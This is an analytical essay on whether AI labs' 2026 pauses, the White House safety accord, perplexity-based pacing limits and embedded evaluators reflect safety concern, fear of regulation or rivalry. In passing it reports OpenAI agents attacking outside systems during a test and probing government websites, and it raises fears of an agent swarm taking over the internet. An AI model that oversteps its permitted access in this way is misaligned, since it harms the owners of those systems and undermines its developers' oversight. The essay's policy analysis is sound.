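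Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers during one. He said developers could now coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead.

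The accident was therefore part of the reason, but politics probably mattered too. The statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. However, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, thought Congress was unlikely to pass AI rules before the end of the year, so the companies may have feared later legislation more than immediate action.

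Rivalry is hard to rule out as a motive. Agreeing with a competitor on social media requires no sacrifice, and a company that is behind would gain if the leader slowed down. Altman appeared to give up more when he announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do. But OpenAI could still raise money privately, and by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion, so postponing the share sale did not mean it had stopped competing.

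### The second pause and the White House accord

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Hours later it paused the training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to pause again as new problems came up.

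OpenAI's condition for resuming depends on its own safeguards and not on what Google or Anthropic does, so the pause was a response to an accident rather than one side of an agreement. Fear of regulation may have affected the timing, since the agents had been on government sites and lawmakers were already pressing the companies to slow down. A purely financial motive is harder to rule out, because a company facing lawsuits over its safety record could save money by pausing.

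Four days later, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
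- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

The accord put little of the signatories' relative standing at risk, because all six accepted the same controls and none of those controls limits how fast a company may move. It also suited companies and an administration that preferred self-regulation to a law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump backed more data centres alongside the signing, and that a ten-person oversight board is planned. So fear of regulation explains the accord fairly well, though not necessarily for every signatory. *Trump's AI "constitution"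 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

If the companies keep to it, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because outside auditors would check their work. The more successful agreements in other industries had both outside checks and some way to punish a breach, but it is unclear what would happen to an AI company that ignored its auditor.

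### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety for everyone

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes two further steps that Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training any new frontier model before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

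The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. The table gives median estimates of how much these measures would delay AI, made by Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

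| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These numbers are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The delay grows from the first milestone to the second, presumably because a lag in one generation of models delays the next.

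The Straits Times takes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure. Relative standing offers a more general explanation. If Anthropic alone waits 14 days, it could lose about two weeks to its competitors by the time AI automates research. If a law requires a 90-day wait, no company it covers loses ground to another. Anthropic can therefore consistently want a much longer wait for all companies than it accepts for itself, just as a hockey player could want a rule requiring helmets and still play without one.

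The size of the gap suggests that losing ground to competitors matters a good deal to Anthropic, but it doesn't show why. Amodei may also be asking for 60 to 90 days in law partly because he gives up nothing by asking.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay probably matters less than it sounds. Lifland estimates that it delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay could still be expensive if the next model reaches customers six weeks late. In that case, Anthropic gave up more revenue than competitive position, a trade that a company focused on leading would accept more readily than one that cared only about profit.

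Anthropic denied that any incident lay behind the delay. Amodei said the delay had freed staff for security work and helped them fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. He announced it with his legislative proposals, so he may well have hoped it would make them more persuasive. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's share price, which had fallen below its initial $83 the week before but rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors make every delay impossible.

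Within hours, OpenAI published two safety principles of its own for the whole industry. Many readers were unimpressed by both companies. 凤凰网 quotes one who thought they were using alarm about AI to avoid competing with Google, open-source developers and China. That theory fits the proposals for new rules better than it fits OpenAI's pauses, which restricted only OpenAI.

### How to measure speed

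Companies that want to slow down together need some way to tell how fast each of them is going. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November. His measure is perplexity, which records how badly a model does at predicting the next fragment of a text after pretraining. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed that AI developers promise not to cross a set limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76, a perplexity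 of 2.1. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the data, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and arguing that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of any training after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because OpenAI trained o1 further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A limit on pretraining alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

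Developers could also cheat by manipulating the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit of this kind but prefer other methods, partly for this reason. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

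The two companies' scores are also not comparable, because each uses its own code as the test. One advantage is that the scores don't show who is ahead, and in laboratory markets people cooperated less when they could see one another's earnings. But the same numerical limit would then not hold both companies to the same standard. At OpenAI's recent pace, a mismatch of 0.01 between two scales would equal about three weeks of progress, enough to matter to close rivals. An outside evaluator could apply the same standard without publishing comparable scores by giving every developer's models the same secret test and announcing only whether each was over the limit.

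OpenAI took a risk by publishing its scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki judged shared safety measures more important. A company with a very high rivalry weight would be unlikely to publish such figures, though it might if they showed it well ahead.

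By 8 December the companies agreed on measuring but not on the limit, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that they disagreed about both the unit and the threshold. The disagreement could be purely scientific, since Kaplan's objections are good and Pachocki had raised some of them himself. But Fearon's account of bargaining also applies, because any measure favours somebody, and parties that expect the terms to last have more reason to hold out for a measure that suits them.

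### Whether rivals took advantage

A competitor could use a pause to pull ahead. There are few public signs that any competitor rushed to exploit OpenAI's pauses or promptly matched them.

OpenAI paused the training of new models but kept selling existing ones. Four days after its second pause, it launched a range of products for developers and consumers, including a personal assistant. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about six weeks after that pause. Developing a model usually takes months, so Anthropic had probably done much of the work before OpenAI paused, and the release isn't good evidence that Anthropic exploited the pause. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and held back one model from full internal use, which looks like a partial and late match for OpenAI's pause.

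Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not seem to have announced a comparable pause. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a company can speed up or slow down training without telling anybody.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). They would probably say this whether or not it was true, but data on the pace of development make it plausible. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that. Six weeks of progress at the newer rate equals nearly ten months at the older one. If its rivals keep going, a developer that pauses for six weeks therefore falls much further behind than it would have a few years ago.

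No single motive explains all these events. Accidents explain both of OpenAI's pauses but not Anthropic's call in June, or its delay in November if Amodei's account is right. Fear of regulation is a better explanation for the September statements and the accord, which required almost no sacrifice, than for a halt to training. The desire to lead, for profit or for its own sake, can't explain why anyone paused, but it may explain why the pauses were short or narrow and why nobody promised to stay paused.

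### Joint work that leaves nobody behind

The companies cooperate more readily when none of them has to lose ground to the others. In mid-September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, so the work had started before Amodei's essay appeared. Lehane compared it to aviation, in which competitors have shared safety information for decades. An airline can learn why another's engine failed and fly more safely without losing passengers, and an AI developer can learn from a rival's accident without giving up its lead.

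Anthropic and OpenAI also cooperated on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December after they had told the US government, announced the discoveries but withheld the details. Each company gave up the chance to claim the discovery for itself, but publishing jointly ensured that neither lost the credit to the other, and neither had to slow its work on AI. The two companies can evidently cooperate on a shared danger, but agreeing to a slowdown that changed which of them was ahead would be a much harder test.

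### Antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay new AI models could look like such an agreement. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised.

A good purpose is not an automatic defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make a rather similar argument.

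A company can pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Making its pause conditional on a rival's carries more antitrust risk, although a stable agreement would need that condition. Even inviting a competitor to coordinate can lead to enforcement. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission took action against the truck-rental company U-Haul for inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors.

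OpenAI's leaders have played down antitrust law as an obstacle to cooperation on safety. Altman said the company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Lehane held that collective safety outweighed the need for one. Their position is reasonable for sharing information about accidents, but less clearly so for a joint limit on the speed of AI development. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt some cooperation from antitrust law, but Kitson describes it as covering only the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage.

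Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, since companies that obey the same legal limit on the pace of AI development aren't colluding, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby for such a limit together. Amodei therefore has a legitimate reason to ask for a law instead of a private agreement, but a company that doesn't want to slow down can also use the lack of a law as an excuse until Congress acts.

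### Evaluators inside the company

A 14-day wait is very hard to check from outside, because only people inside Anthropic can see whether a researcher uses the new model on the third day. A competitor could not find out until the firm that cheated had already gained the advantage. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September are meant to solve this problem. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, much like the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and would report incidents. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, so they could in principle discover a breach within days.

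Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. This is perhaps the best example from these months of one company copying another's safety measure. It fits Amodei's "race to the top", but a company that only wanted to avoid looking less careful than its rival would also have copied the measure.

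OpenAI's later proposals are less reassuring on this point because, according to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's essay nor the one by Altman and Brockman names an outside verifier. A developer needs one to reassure its rivals, since it would otherwise be checking its own compliance.

Evaluators who depend on a company's permission can also lose their access, which a bank supervisor can't. The company is most likely to want to withdraw permission when the evaluators find something serious. Amodei now proposes that the law require all frontier developers to grant this kind of access, which would prevent them from withdrawing it.

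Evaluators' publications raise a further difficulty because competitors can read them too. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The public has good reason to know this, but a competitor that fears falling behind Anthropic could respond by going faster.

### The lead over China

The most common objection to a slowdown is that Chinese developers wouldn't take part, and Amodei largely accepts it. In his September essay, he wrote that American companies' lead over "authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's, limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slow down more than that lead allows, he argued, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

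The lead limits the total delay, not how long a slowdown can last. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their former speed, while Chinese developers continue at the speed that the Americans used to have. The lead is gone after

L / (1 − s) months.

A six-month American lead over Chinese developers would last two years if the Americans slowed to three quarters of their former speed, and one year if they slowed to half. Either way, they would gain six months in total for safety work. The lead may last longer than this if Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy. It may also run out sooner if the Americans have overestimated it.

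Anthropic has said that the United States has a substantial advantage in computing power but that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in the models themselves. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on the export of advanced chips, which would lengthen the American lead and allow more time for pacing. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and has room to take reasonable precautions.

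Lifland doubts that a lead of this size would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many more years of slowdown than the American lead allows. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. The two disagree mainly about how hard it is to make very powerful AI safe. A modest slowdown within the lead makes sense if a year or two of extra work would be enough, but it would only postpone the problem if the work would take ten years.

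Amodei wants negotiations with China. In his view, the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. Such a limit is meant to preserve the existing order, so it would meet the same objection that Japan eventually raised to the naval treaty, because a country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept second place.

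Distrust of China can be a sincere reason for an AI company not to slow down, but a company that cared only about being first could cite it too. One way to tell the difference is to ask what the company would do if China agreed to stop. By December, according to a headline in Digital Journal, Amodei backed a global pause if China was included. A person who really feared China would say that, but someone who only wanted to lead could also say it safely while China shows no sign of agreeing.

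On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules written in their own favour) or an election-season stunt. The challenge was clever, because slowing down voluntarily would hurt a company that only wanted to restrict its rivals. It was also odd coming from Sacks, who thought that slowing down would help China.

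OpenAI paused within two weeks and Anthropic postponed its next model before the end of November, so both passed Sacks's test as he had worded it. But he hadn't said how much they would have to give up. If Lifland is right that the six-week delay held back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, a purely selfish company could have accepted it. A stricter test would require a pause long enough to let a competitor take the lead, which no developer has yet announced.
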